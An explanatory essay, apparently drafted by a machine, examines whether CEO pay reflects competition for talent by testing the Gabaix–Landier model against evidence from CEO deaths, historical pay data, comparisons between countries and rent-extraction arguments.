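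When every firm becomes eight times as large, every bidder has eight times as much at stake. If pay stayed where it was, each board would see that a slightly better CEO was now worth far more than the extra cost, and would try to hire one. They cannot all succeed, because there are no more good managers than before. The bidding stops only when every step in pay has risen eightfold. Nobody has improved or changed jobs, and each firm has the same CEO as before at eight times the pay. (This ignores the least talented CEO's pay, which is small compared with pay at the top.)

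The formula predicts that, across firms in the same year, pay rises with firm size raised to the power γ − β/α, or one third. Over time, if γ is 1, it predicts that pay at large firms rises in proportion to the size of large firms. A sixfold rise in their size should therefore raise pay sixfold, whereas applying the one-third exponent would give a factor of only 1.8.

A CEO should earn more than the CEO of an equally large firm abroad if the reference firm in their own country is larger. Suppose that the 250th firm in the United States is eight times as large as the 250th firm in Germany. The typical large American firm should then pay its CEO eight times as much as its German counterpart does. An American firm should pay four times as much as a German firm of the same size, because it competes with larger firms for managers. This prediction assumes that managers are equally talented in both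 countries and look for work only in their own country. In a fully international market, all firms would share one reference firm, and the CEO's country would make no difference to pay.

### Why enlarging the firm does not pay

A CEO who enlarges a firm by buying other companies ends up with about the same pay. If the CEO of a $25 billion firm makes acquisitions until it is worth $200 billion, the firm's size rises eightfold and the formula gives double the pay. That pay goes to whoever runs a firm of that size once the market has sorted managers again. The CEO is no more talented than before, so no other board will offer more. The enlarged firm now gains more from a better manager and can hire the one ranked 31st for $17 million. The old CEO goes to a firm worth about $25 billion, at about the old pay.

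According to Gabaix and Landier, a CEO's pay depends on how talented the market thinks the CEO is, not directly on the size of the firm. Expanding the firm can still bring a raise if it convinces other boards that the CEO is better than they had thought.

Real firms rarely replace a CEO just because they have outgrown that person. Edmans and colleagues observe that large acquisitions do not seem to lead to a change of CEO, except as a punishment. They suggest that dismissing a CEO may be too costly, or that the CEO may know things about the firm that an outsider does not. In either case, the CEO can bargain for some of the gains from growth.

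Bebchuk and Grinstein found that CEO pay rose after firms expanded, and they took this as a sign that CEOs have power over their boards. *The Economics of Super Managers* (Baranchuk, MacDonald and Yang, 2011) cites their study but argues that good managers would both expand their firms and earn more in a competitive market. The raises fit either explanation, but they give CEOs a motive to expand that the simple model lacks.

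### What the formula holds constant

The prediction that pay keeps pace with firm size assumes a fixed supply of talent. If the number of candidates doubles, with the same mix of abilities, the top managers are better than before but more similar in ability, so each has closer substitutes. The gap in ability between one rank and the next shrinks by a factor of 2^β, and pay at a given rank falls by 37 per cent. *CEOs and the economics of superstars* (Gabaix, 2022), a set of lecture slides, gives the growing number of candidates from India and from business schools as a possible reason why American CEO pay has risen little since 2003.

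If all firms grew eightfold, the number of CEO candidates would have to rise about 23-fold to keep pay where it was. Population growth may add few candidates. If boards consider only people who have held one of the top five posts at the 10,000 largest firms, there are 50,000 candidates however many people live in the country. Gabaix and Landier estimate from rough data on 17 countries that doubling the population enlarges the pool by only about 18 per cent, and they cannot rule out that it has no effect.

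In the long run, high pay should draw more people into management, which would weaken the link between firm size and pay. But Gabaix and Landier have no measure of the supply of managerial talent, so defenders of the model can explain slow pay growth by assuming that supply increased. This makes the model harder to test.

Taking firm size as given is also questionable. Edmans and colleagues describe a 1978 theory by Robert Lucas in which size instead depends on the manager, who gathers as much capital and labour as he or she can use well. In a simple version, the CEO receives a fixed share of the firm's value, so a firm eight times as large pays eight times as much. Roberts's law is evidence against this version, and so favours treating size as fixed. But firms do change size to suit their managers. In the model by Baranchuk and colleagues, each firm chooses its size, its manager and the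 manager's incentives together. When demand for an industry's products grows, its firms expand, those with the best managers expand most, and the size elasticity of pay rises.

As a first check, they divided the economy into twelve industries and found that the link between pay and firm size had tightened in six, where sales had also grown faster. This evidence is limited, but if the pattern is real, the exponent of one third, which the formula treats as constant, may change while firms are growing.

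The assumption that firm sizes are fixed also leaves unexplained why firms do not merge to share the best managers. In the three-firm example, A adds $30 million to the $100 billion firm and B adds $10 million to the $50 billion firm. If the two firms merged under A, the gain would be $45 million instead of $40 million, and the merged firm would have only one CEO to pay. Ian Dew-Becker raises this objection in an email published in Marginal Revolution's *CEO compensation and the marginal product of the CEO* (2007). He compares CEOs with fund managers, whose returns may well fall if their funds suddenly double in size. Without a similar limit on CEOs, Gabaix and Landier have to assume that firms never merge. He argues that this assumption would be harmless in many economic models, but in this one firm size determines pay.

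The formula also requires all large firms to grow in proportion. If only the largest firm grew eightfold, the formula would double its CEO's predicted pay, although rival bids would hardly change, as in the three-firm example. The formula fails here because firm sizes no longer follow the power law used to derive it. When growth is concentrated in a few giant firms, one has to calculate pay from the assignment equation by adding up the steps.

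Even when all firms grow together, the reason for their growth can affect how much CEO pay rises. The lecture slides list globalisation, information technology, lower interest rates and investors' greater willingness to take risks as possible reasons. Lower interest rates raise market values without raising current profits, so they make talent more valuable only if a CEO's decisions have lasting effects. Between 1980 and 2003 the market value of the 500 largest American firms rose about sixfold while their earnings rose only about 2.5-fold, so the predicted rise in pay depends heavily on how long a CEO's influence lasts.

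The predicted change in pay over time depends most on γ, which a single year's data cannot determine. If α is 1, any value of γ fits Roberts's law equally well as long as β = γ − 1/3. The table gives three such pairs of γ and β, and the factor by which pay rises in each of three comparisons.

| γ | β | One firm eight times as large as another | All firms grow eightfold | Equally large firms, but one country's reference firm is eight times as large |
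|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last row combines the bell curve, which simple theories of hiring imply, with a CEO whose influence grows slowly with firm size. In that case, growth in other firms would not affect a CEO's pay. Only data from several years or countries can distinguish these cases. Baker and Hall found that the productivity of a CEO's effort rises less than in proportion to firm size. That finding does not show which case is right, because Gabaix and Landier refer to a model with γ equal to 1 that also predicts it.

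Their main evidence for a γ of 1 is that pay and firm size have grown at similar rates since 1970, and *CEO Pay and Firm Size* (Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, 2014) supports the same value for 2004 to 2011. But they also wanted to explain that growth in pay, and they estimate γ by attributing all of it to firm size. The true γ is below 1 if new technology raised C over the same period by making CEOs' decisions matter more, and above 1 if the supply of talent grew.

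## How much better the best CEOs are

Given data on pay and firm size, Gabaix and Landier's formula implies that tiny differences in talent would justify CEO pay in a competitive market. Studies of firms whose CEO moves, falls ill or dies often find much larger effects.

### The calibration for 2004

Gabaix and Landier asked how much the 250th firm would gain if it could replace its CEO for a year with the best CEO in the market, at no extra cost. With their 2004 figures (a firm worth $25 billion, pay of $8.34 million and a B × C of 2.8 millionths), the talent gap at rank n is worth 0.0000028 × n^(−1/3) of a firm's value. Adding up the gaps from rank 1 to rank 250 gives

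1.5 × 0.0000028 × (250^(2/3) − 1) = 0.00016

or 0.016 per cent. At the 250th firm that comes to about $4.1 million, half of what its own CEO earns.

CEOs' pay differs far more than their talent. If firm sizes follow Zipf's law and pay rises with the cube root of firm size, CEO number 1 earns 250^(1/3) = 6.3 times as much as CEO number 250, or about $52.5 million against $8.34 million.

The next table applies the same numbers to four firms. For each, it shows how much the firm would gain in a year from having CEO number 1 instead of its own CEO, and how much extra pay it would have to offer.

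| Firm's rank | Firm's value | Gain from CEO number 1 | Extra pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.1 trillion | $7.7 million | $10.8 million |
| 10 | $625 billion | $9.6 million | $28 million |
| 250 | $25 billion | $4.1 million | $44 million |
| 1,000 | $6.25 billion | $2.6 million | $47 million |

None of them would make the offer. The largest firm would save $44 million by switching to CEO number 250 but lose about $1 billion in value.

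These figures exaggerate pay at the very top because Zipf's law makes the largest firm too large (here $6.25 trillion). With realistic firm sizes, the steps in pay near the top would be smaller, and CEO number 1's pay premium would be below 530 per cent. The talent estimate also depends on how steeply pay rises with firm size. It increases from 0.016 to 0.026 per cent if the elasticity is 0.45, as Edmans and colleagues estimated, instead of one third.

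The calibration assumes that a CEO's decisions in one year raise profits permanently. If they affected only that year's earnings, the same gain in value would be a larger share of those earnings, about 0.24 per cent for a firm worth 15 times its earnings (Gabaix and Landier give 0.284, apparently an error).

They also give an argument that does not need power laws. Suppose the $25 billion firm could hire a better CEO for an extra $25 million, or 0.1 per cent of its value. If the board expected that person to raise the firm's value by more than this, it would make the offer. Since it does not, it must expect a gain of at most 0.1 per cent.

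This argument gives only an upper limit. For CEO number 1, who costs $44 million more, the limit is 0.18 per cent, eleven times the calibrated figure. The argument also assumes that boards try to maximise shareholder value and consider every candidate. A board that fears a public outcry over pay, or looks only at people it already knows, might turn down a CEO worth far more than the extra cost.

### What talent is worth in total

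Terviö estimated the talent gaps without assuming that they follow a power law. He took CEO pay and market value at the 1,000 largest American firms and smoothed the relation between them so that pay always rose with size. He then divided each step in pay between adjacent ranks by the size of the firm at that rank to get the talent gap.

Market value first needs some adjustment because, as Autor explains, part of it reflects capital that a firm could sell to another firm, and part reflects the CEOs investors expect in the future. Terviö had to assume how quickly a CEO's influence fades, how fast firms grow and what return investors require. He tried a range of values and reported the most extreme results.

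He calculated that if CEOs no better than the 1,000th best had run all 1,000 firms in 2004, the loss would have been $21–25 billion. His 2003 draft, which Gabaix and Landier cite, put the loss for 1999 at $25–37 billion. The CEOs earned $5 billion in total that year. At the 500th firm, having the best CEO instead of the 1,000th best was worth only about $10 million.

With Gabaix and Landier's numbers for 2004, the same thought experiment gives a total of about $16 billion. Total pay is about $8 billion, of which only $2.6 billion is pay above what CEO number 1,000 earns. So CEOs receive about a sixth of the value their extra talent creates. Shareholders keep the rest, because the rival bids come from smaller firms.

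### The problem of inferring talent from pay

Both calculations infer talent from pay, so they cannot also be evidence that talent explains pay. Terviö's method converts any pattern of pay that rises with firm size into a set of talent gaps. If CEOs of large firms used their influence over boards to double the pay gap between each firm and the next larger one, the method would give talent gaps twice as wide, and the model would fit just as well. Terviö's conclusions assume a perfectly competitive market, and he says that how much of CEO pay such a market explains is an open question.

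Answering the objection requires a measure of talent that does not use pay. Gabaix and Landier suggest a partial check using professional sport, where ability is easier to measure. The check is whether athletes become rarer near the upper limit of ability in the way that a β of 2/3 implies. A more direct approach is to compare firms' performance under different CEOs, or without one.

### Managers who change firms

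Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed just over 500 top managers who each worked for at least three years at two or more large American firms between 1969 and 1999. They estimated a fixed effect for each manager, meaning the part of a firm's results that follows the manager from firm to firm. The average return on assets (profit as a share of the firm's assets) was 16 per cent. A manager at the 75th percentile raised a firm's return by about 3 percentage points, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by the same amount.

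They also used variance decomposition to measure how much of the variation in returns is associated with who the managers are. Firm size and differences between firms and years explained 72 per cent of the variation. Adding the identity of the CEO raised this to 74 per cent, and adding other top executives raised it to 77 per cent.

Later work casts doubt on these estimates. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate the study and mostly found weaker effects. They then randomly reassigned managers in the data to firms where they had never worked, and the results were generally as strong as with the real data. This is probably because profits tend to stay high or low for several years in a row, so any manager matched to those years appears to affect profits.

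Boards also choose when to change CEO, often when they want other changes too. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) therefore looked at departures that boards had not chosen, such as deaths. Firms' policies changed no more than usual after these departures, but they changed more than usual after departures that boards had chosen, and more still when the firm probably had many candidates. This suggests that boards pick a CEO for the changes they want. But managers did not seem to carry a style from one employer to the next.

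### CEOs in hospital

In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) studied how firms perform when their CEO is temporarily absent. They linked hospital records to data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. A CEO's ten-day hospital stay lowered operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8 per cent of its average. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely.

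Ten days in hospital usually means a much longer absence. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, while those who did not go to hospital missed seven. Poor profits might also make CEOs ill, or CEOs might put off treatment until business was slow. To check for this, the researchers looked separately at illnesses unrelated to stress and at the deadliest diseases, and found similar effects. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large as for CEOs.

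This is good evidence that CEOs are useful, but it compares a working CEO with an absent one. In the assignment model, pay depends on the difference between a CEO and the next best candidate. The firms were also small and medium-sized, as INSEAD (2020) notes, and the effects were large in family firms and in firms without a board. A company with thousands of managers can probably cope better with a CEO's absence.

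### CEOs who die suddenly

When a CEO dies without warning, the change in the share price shows how investors compare that CEO with the likely successor. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023, revised May 2026) examines 152 sudden deaths at listed American firms between 1980 and 2012. Over the four trading days around the news, shares fell an average of 1.0 per cent relative to the market, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

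That average is small, but it combines large rises and falls. In a tenth of cases shares fell by at least 13 per cent, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11 per cent. The equivalent figures for an ordinary four-day period were about 6 per cent each way. On average, prices moved 3.6 percentage points more than they normally would.

Shares fell by 3.4 per cent on average when a CEO under 59 died and rose by 4.4 per cent when a CEO over 65 died. For founders, they fell by 5.9 per cent and rose by 7.0 per cent. The deaths of older CEOs raised share prices mainly when the CEO had also held the job for a long time. Jenter and colleagues suggest that such CEOs had become hard to remove.

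Investors seem to have judged these CEOs fairly well. Over the next three years, the failure rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than at comparable firms for the third of firms with the worst share-price reactions, and 5.7 points lower for the third with the best. Profitability also tended to move in the same direction as the share price had.

Craig Crossland and colleagues studied 240 sudden CEO deaths between 1950 and 2009 and found that the market's reactions had increased markedly over time, according to Carrier Management's *How have shareholders' perceptions of significance of chief executive officers changed over time?* (2016). If reactions did grow, that would fit a rise in C, the importance of talent at every firm.

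These results are hard to explain with the assignment model. With a continuum of managers, a firm can always find a replacement almost as good, so a CEO's death should leave the share price unchanged, however talented the CEO was. Jenter and colleagues conclude that there must be noticeable gaps between one manager and the next in the ranking, and between one firm and the next. Bargaining can then leave shareholders with part of the gain from a good match, which they lose when the CEO dies.

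Gaps of this kind explain why share prices fall but not why they rise. In a market without obstacles, a firm that could do better with a different CEO would already have hired one. A rise in the share price therefore means that the CEO was wrong for the firm or was paid more than the value they added.

### Why the direct estimates are so much larger

A movement of 3.6 per cent is more than 200 times the calibrated 0.016 per cent. Part of the difference arises because the calibration covers one year in office, while a death ends all the years the CEO would have stayed. But ten years at 0.016 per cent would come to only about 0.16 per cent, which is less than a twentieth of 3.6 per cent.

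The firms are also very different, with median assets of only $92 million in the full sample of CEO deaths, which includes those that followed an illness. If such a firm's shares are worth about as much as its assets, 3.6 per cent is about $3 million, comparable to a CEO's annual pay at a small company. Among the largest third of firms in the sample, shares rose by an average of 1.6 per cent after a sudden death, again not distinguishable from zero. Individual deaths at large firms may still have had big effects, with gains at some firms cancelling out losses at others.

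Gabaix and Landier compare managers who are all among the 250 best in the market. A small firm that loses its CEO may have to choose from a much more varied group. Jenter and colleagues cite Sauvagnat and Schivardi (2024), who found that the deaths of Italian executives harmed firms only where few other executives were nearby.

Some of what a firm loses is knowledge that is useful only there, such as which customers matter or whom to trust. Other firms would not pay for this knowledge, so it can be very valuable without raising the CEO's market pay. But it is only part of the loss. Betzer, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied 164 sudden deaths and 345 other departures unrelated to performance, and found that CEOs with general skills were worth more to shareholders. The disruption of changing leaders is also part of the loss, though Jenter and colleagues found that the speed and type of succession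 explained little of the variation in share prices.

Gabaix and Landier point out that their estimate refers to expected talent, so the true differences are surely greater. The greater differences could explain large differences in profits, but not large share-price reactions, because investors also rely on expectations. These reactions predicted later performance, so some of the differences between CEOs must have been visible in advance.

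CEO pay would be surprisingly low if boards at the biggest firms could see large differences in general talent. Suppose they knew that CEO number 1 would add 1 per cent more to a firm's value each year than CEO number 250. The $25 billion firm could then gain $250 million by paying $44 million more for CEO number 1, and rival bids would push pay far above its actual level. So the large effects in the direct studies must come mostly from smaller firms or from knowledge that other firms don't want, or else firms don't compete much for CEOs.

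### Testing whether pay matches talent

Share prices are too noisy to confirm the calibration. Judging by the ordinary four-day price movements in the study by Jenter and colleagues, detecting an average effect of 0.16 per cent would take about 3,600 sudden CEO deaths, and they found 152 in 33 years. Detecting a one-year effect of 0.016 per cent would take about 360,000.

Researchers can still test whether the CEOs who add more value also earn more. Bertrand and Schoar found that managers who improved performance more were paid more, but their estimates of managers' effects on performance are now in doubt. In *What death can tell* (2014), Nguyen and Nielsen compared pay with share-price reactions to the sudden deaths of 81 CEOs and 68 other executives. According to Jenter and colleagues, Nguyen and Nielsen concluded that many executives were overpaid.

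Even a clear link between pay and performance would not show that CEO pay is at the competitive level, since CEOs could earn more for being better and still earn more than a competitive market would pay. A stronger test would measure managers' ability before they became CEOs, for example from the results of the divisions they ran, and check whether the differences in their later pay match the assignment equation.

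## Whether CEO pay has followed firm size

Economists can test one prediction of Gabaix and Landier's formula without measuring talent. If γ is 1, and neither the talent gaps nor the importance of talent changes, pay at large firms should rise and fall in proportion to the size of large firms. In American records, which go back almost ninety years, pay barely followed firm size before the mid-1970s, followed it fairly closely from about 1980 to 2011, and has probably fallen behind since.

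### The flat decades

Frydman and Saks (2010), in *Executive Compensation: A New View from a Long-Term Perspective*, collected pay data by hand from company reports going back to 1936. Their sample combines the 50 largest listed American firms in each of 1940, 1960 and 1990, for a total of 101 firms. For each firm, they recorded the pay of the three best-paid officers in every available year up to 2005, valuing options at their estimated worth on the day of the grant. The median in this sample roughly matches pay at the 150th largest listed firm.

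| Period | Median CEO pay | Median pay of the three best-paid officers |
|---|---|---|
| 1936–39 | $1.11 million | $0.85 million |
| 1946–49 | $0.90 million | $0.72 million |
| 1950s | $0.97 million | $0.77 million |
| 1960s | $0.99 million | $0.83 million |
| 1970s | $1.17 million | $0.93 million |
| 1980s | $1.81 million | $1.33 million |
| 1990s | $4.09 million | $2.36 million |
| 2000–05 | $9.20 million | $4.08 million |

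All amounts are in 2000 dollars. The typical CEO earned less in the 1960s than in the late 1930s, although firms had grown a great deal in between. If pay had kept up with the value of firms, it would have more than tripled between 1950 and 1968, but the median for the three officers rose by about a tenth between 1950 and 1970.

Executives may have received more pay in forms that the company reports left out, such as pensions and perks, especially when income tax rates were very high. Frydman and Saks calculated that these benefits would have had to reach $1.6 million a year by 1968 for total pay to keep up with firm value. They considered this improbable, since it was about twice all the pay they could observe.

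They also estimated γ, the percentage rise in pay when the average firm grows by one per cent, at 0.14 for 1946–75 and 0.94 for 1976–2005. Across firms in the same year, pay rose with size at a similar rate in both periods. So Roberts's law held throughout, while the prediction about all firms growing together held only in the second period. This fits poorly with the assignment model, in which the same competing bids produce both results.

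In other data, the change comes earlier. Kaplan's *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States* found that the ratio of CEO pay to firm market value at large companies was similar to its level in the late 1970s and lower than before the 1960s. *CEO Pay and Firm Size* cites Kaplan's work as evidence that the theory fits from 1960 onwards. The two findings are compatible, because the ratio can return to its old level even if pay did not follow changes in firm value in between. But neither finding explains the 1940s and 1950s.

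Gabaix and Landier call the flat decades a puzzle and list several possible explanations. More people may have acquired the skills to run a large company, which would have held pay down. The update adds that the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, and the growth of business schools could have had this effect. Trade unions or public disapproval may have restrained pay. CEOs' decisions may have mattered less when the job was more routine. γ may have been lower until new technology let one person influence a large firm more easily. Firms may also have promoted from within and seldom hired from each other.

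The last explanation concerns the model's central mechanism, competition for managers. If no other firm makes offers to a company's managers, the growth of other firms gives its board no reason to raise their pay. Frydman and Saks object to a related theory, in which pay rose because managers' skills became more useful outside their own firms, on the grounds that skills probably changed slowly and smoothly, whereas the trend in pay changed sharply in the 1970s. Hiring habits could have changed faster than skills, since a few firms that start recruiting outsiders force others to respond. Still, all these explanations defend the model by adding something that its supporters have not measured for the period.

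### The sixfold rise

Between 1980 and 2003, the average value of the 500 largest American firms rose about sixfold after inflation, and so did CEO pay. Gabaix and Landier measured pay with two flawed indices. The first covers CEOs in the S&P 500. It leaves out options before 1978, which exaggerates the later growth, and from 1978 to 1991 it counts them when executives exercised them, which ties measured pay to share prices. The second uses an earlier version of Frydman and Saks's data, which cover fewer firms and include executives below the CEO.

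Gabaix and Landier also compared yearly changes in pay with the previous year's changes in firm value from 1970 to 2003. They estimated γ at 1.14 with the first index and 0.87 with the second. The standard errors were about 0.3, so neither estimate rules out a γ of two thirds. At that value, a sixfold rise in firm size would raise pay only 3.3-fold.

The near-perfect match over the whole period is weaker evidence than it looks. Two series that both rise for 25 years will appear closely related even if neither affects the other. The number of computers in use, for example, would also have tracked CEO pay. When Frydman and Saks added a smooth time trend to their regression for 1976–2005, the effect of average market value fell from 0.97 to 0.75, and the effect of sales, another measure of size, went from strongly positive to negative. When they compared yearly changes instead of levels, the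 effect of market value fell to 0.21. They concluded that the close link in recent decades may reflect two upward trends rather than a causal effect.

That conclusion may go too far. Their comparison of yearly changes followed individual executives, so it missed any increase that came when a firm paid a new CEO more than the last one. Boards may also take several years to respond to the market. Marginal Revolution's *Update on CEO pay* (2007) predicted that pay would lag behind firm value for long stretches and then catch up quickly. A comparison of start and end points would capture such a link, which yearly changes would understate. But allowing for a longer lag also makes the theory harder to disprove.

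The result also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Nagel (2010), in *The Effect of Labor Market Demand on U.S. CEO Pay Since 1980*, removed what he considered unintended biases from the test and found that growth in firm size explained at most a third of the rise in pay between 1980 and 2003. One problem he noticed was that Gabaix and Landier had accidentally left out some banks, because the database often lacked a tax item needed to calculate a bank's value. *CEO Pay and Firm Size* puts these banks back, restricts the sample to firms based in the United States, and still finds that pay and firm size grew at similar rates, so the missing banks alone cannot explain the disagreement.

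Even if the link between firm size and CEO pay is real, larger firm size may not have caused the higher pay. In the model by Baranchuk and colleagues, growing demand for a firm's products raises both its size and its CEO's pay. The simple test instead treats firm size as given and attributes the whole rise in pay to it.

### Own size and reference size

In the formula, pay depends on the size of the CEO's own firm and the size of a reference firm. Gabaix and Landier tested both effects together with data for 1992 to 2004. For the 1,000 largest firms each year, they related CEO pay to the previous year's value of the CEO's own firm and of the 250th largest firm, which was the reference firm. Pay was 0.37 per cent higher for each one per cent increase in the size of the CEO's own firm, and 0.72 per cent higher for each one per cent increase in the size of the reference firm. The formula predicts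 0.33 and 0.67 per cent when γ is 1 and β is 2/3.

According to these estimates, a firm that doubles in size while the reference firm stays the same size pays its CEO 29 per cent more. If the reference firm doubles and the CEO's own firm stays the same size, pay rises by 65 per cent. If both double, pay slightly more than doubles.

The two numbers add up to 1.09. This sum estimates γ, because both sizes rise together when all firms grow. Across eight versions of the regression, which used 500 or 1,000 firms and adjusted differently for industry and for lasting differences between firms, the sum was always between 1.03 and 1.11. None of these sums is statistically distinguishable from 1.

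The effect of the reference firm is the more interesting result, since a theory in which only a CEO's own firm matters would not predict it. It is also less certain. The main regression has 7,936 observations, but the reference firm's size has only one value each year, so its estimated effect depends on about a dozen values. Anything else that raised pay at all large firms during those years would look like an effect of the reference firm. An obvious candidate is stock options, which became a much larger part of executive pay in the 1990s.

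### The crash and the recovery

The financial crisis allowed a better test, because the size of large firms fell sharply and then recovered. *CEO Pay and Firm Size* compares changes in average CEO pay with changes in two measures of firm size, total value (equity plus debt) and equity alone. The last two rows of the table give the γ that each comparison implies.

| | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 |
|---|---|---|
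| Total value of the 500 largest firms | −17.4% | +19% |
| Equity value of the 500 largest firms | −37.9% | +27% |
| CEO pay | −27.7% | +22% |
| γ implied by total value | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| γ implied by equity value | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Pay moved in the same direction as firm size both times, and by a broadly similar amount. Two upward trends could not produce this pattern. But pay fell much more than firms' total value and much less than their equity value, so the crash alone does not show that pay changes in exact proportion to size.

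Some of the fall may have been automatic. If a board gives its CEO the same number of shares or options every year, the value of the award drops with the share price without anyone reconsidering the CEO's worth. To check this, the researchers repeated their regressions for 1992 to 2011 without the 9 per cent of observations in which the number had not changed since the previous year, and got almost the same results. But this check would miss boards that changed the number only slightly.

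The choice between total value and equity makes more difference. The next table shows estimates for the 1,000 largest firms, with size measured first by total value, as in the original study, and then by equity alone.

| Years and measure of size | Effect of own size | Effect of reference size | Sum (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2004, total value | 0.37 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| 1992–2011, total value | 0.33 | 0.69 | 1.02 |
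| 1992–2011, equity value | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

*CEO Pay and Firm Size* describes the equity results as consistent with a γ of 1, but the equity estimate of 0.83 is more than two standard errors below 1. In the yearly changes from 1971 to 2011, the equity estimate is even lower, at 0.64 or 0.41 depending on the pay index, while total value gives 1.01 or 0.82.

Both measures are defensible. Total value does not depend on how a firm divides its funding between shares and debt, and that division should not affect how much a good CEO can achieve. But if firms borrow mainly against safe assets that the CEO hardly influences, equity is closer to the value the CEO can affect. The evidence up to 2011 supports a strong link between pay and the size of large firms, but it supports a γ of exactly 1 only if firm size includes debt.

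Pay for other top executives followed a similar pattern, rising 2.5-fold at the 500 largest firms between 1992 and 2011 while CEO pay rose threefold. The estimated effects of a firm's own size and the reference firm's size on other executives' pay were also similar to those for CEOs. Whatever drove pay up affected other top executives as well as CEOs, although the assignment model fits the CEO's job best.

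### From 2011 to 2025

The years after 2011 are a harder test, because share prices rose so much. The S&P 500 rose from about 1,260 at the end of 2010 to about 5,880 at the end of 2024, more than tripling after inflation. If γ is 1 and the typical large firm grew as fast as the index, CEO pay should have more than tripled too.

CEO pay rose far less than firm size. Median pay in Gabaix and Landier's 2004 figures was $8.34 million in 2000 dollars. Edmans and colleagues found that the S&P 500 median barely moved between 2001 and 2014, so it was probably about the same in 2011. The 2025 median of $17.7 million is worth about $10 million in 2000 dollars, a rise of only about 20 per cent.

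The index overstates how much the typical large firm has grown, because a few giant companies dominate it. The right comparison is with the size of the 250th largest firm, but no series using the original definition runs to 2025. The table shows what γ would be for different amounts of growth in that firm's size, if pay rose by 20 per cent.

| Growth of the reference firm after inflation | Implied γ |
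|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.0 |
| 1.5 times | 0.45 |
| 2 times | 0.26 |
| 3.3 times (as fast as the index) | 0.15 |

Recent market values roughly indicate which row is closest. The 100th largest company was worth $128 billion in mid-2026. Under Zipf's law, the 250th would be worth about $51 billion, or $28 billion in 2000 dollars. The reference firm in the 2004 calibration was worth $25 billion, but that figure included debt and the new one does not. If debt adds 50% to the new figure, the reference firm has grown about 1.7-fold and γ is about 0.35.

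The pay figures are not fully comparable either, because the 2004 median covers the 500 best-paid CEOs and the 2025 median covers S&P 500 CEOs with at least two years in the job. If this makes the 2004 figure a sixth too high, then pay rose by 40 per cent and γ is about 0.65, still well below 1.

The typical large-company CEO's pay has probably not kept pace with firm size since 2011. A larger supply of able managers could explain this, as Gabaix has suggested. Shareholder votes on pay, which became mandatory in 2011, may also have restrained boards. Or pay may eventually catch up, but the gap has been growing for more than a decade.

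A much-quoted series from the Economic Policy Institute seems to show the opposite. *CEO pay surged in 2025* reports that average CEO pay at the 350 largest American firms rose by 14 per cent in 2025 to $27.9 million. It has risen by 1,316 per cent since 1978, or about 14-fold, while typical workers' pay has risen by 28 per cent. The CEO figures must refer to realised pay, because they imply an average of about $24.5 million for 2024, close to the institute's earlier estimate of realised pay and far above its estimate of grant-date pay.

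Large firms have grown by a similar factor over nearly the same period. The average value of the 500 largest rose about fivefold between 1980 and 2011, and the S&P 500 index has more than tripled since, for a combined increase of about 17-fold. This is only weak evidence that γ has been close to 1 over almost half a century, because realised pay includes later gains in share prices and is therefore a poor measure of what boards offered to hire or keep their CEOs.

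This series also did not rise steadily with firm size. The institute's ratio of CEO pay to typical workers' pay was 21 in 1965, rose sharply in the late 1990s and has stayed high since, with dips when share prices fell. In figures published by USW (2019), an American trade union, the ratio was 299 in 2014 and 271 in 2016. It was 325 in 2025. The ratio has risen only slowly since 2014, even though it includes gains from rising share prices and the stock market boomed.

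### Other countries

Comparisons between countries avoid the problem of shared trends. If each country has its own market for CEOs, the formula predicts that pay at firms of equal size is proportional to the size of the country's reference firm raised to the power of about 0.66.

Gabaix and Landier tested this with a consultancy's survey of what a company with $500 million in annual sales paid its CEO in 17 countries around 2001. They measured the reference firm's size by the median profit of each country's 50 largest companies. The estimated exponent was 0.38, with a standard error of 0.10. At that exponent, if one country's reference firm is eight times as large as another's, its CEOs earn 2.2 times as much as CEOs of equally large firms in the other country. The predicted ratio was 3.9.

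The size of large firms still explained about half of the variation in CEO pay between countries. Allowing for population or average income made little difference. Attitudes to inequality, measured by a survey question on whether people need larger income differences as an incentive to work, did not help to explain pay. Family ownership of large companies also made no difference among the 13 countries with data on it.

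Several things could have made the exponent too low. One year's profit is a noisy measure of size, which weakens the estimated relationship. Countries with larger firms may train more managers, which would hold pay down. Firms in different countries also compete for some of the same CEOs. Gabaix and Landier left Belgium out because they considered its market fairly integrated with those of France and the Netherlands. Including it lowers the exponent to 0.21, which shows how much one country can matter in such a small sample. A company with $500 million in sales is also far smaller than the firms for which the formula works best.

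Japan fits the theory worst, because Japanese firms rose enormously in value during the 1980s but there is no sign that CEO pay rose to match. Gabaix and Landier cite a study of tax data by Nakazato, Ramseyer and Rasmusen, which found that Japanese CEOs earned about a third as much as American CEOs at firms of the same size. Gabaix and Landier suggest that Japanese boards rely much more on promoting their own managers, as American boards may have done before the 1970s.

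## Rent extraction, thin markets and pay that spreads between firms

The assignment model assumes that boards compete for managers and pay no more than they must. Many critics of executive pay think CEOs have too much influence over their boards for this to be true. They regard part of CEO pay as rent extraction, meaning pay above the competitive level that a CEO obtains through this influence. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a powerful CEO can also take more from a larger firm.

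### How weak boards could raise pay

*Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem* (Bebchuk and Fried, 2003) argues that directors had little incentive to limit CEO pay. A board seat at one of the 200 largest American companies paid an average of $152,626 in 2001 and brought prestige and useful contacts. Management usually proposed the only list of candidates on the ballot, and the CEO had a large say in that list, so directors who wanted to stay had good reason to please the CEO. They had little to gain from holding pay down, because most of them owned few shares. A director known for haggling over pay would also get fewer invitations to join other boards.

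Talks with an outside candidate come closer to real bargaining, but the directors know they will soon have to work with this person and would be embarrassed if the talks failed. The threat of a takeover is only a weak check on pay. Hostile bidders paid an average premium of 40 per cent in the late 1990s, so managers could waste a lot of value before a bid became worthwhile.

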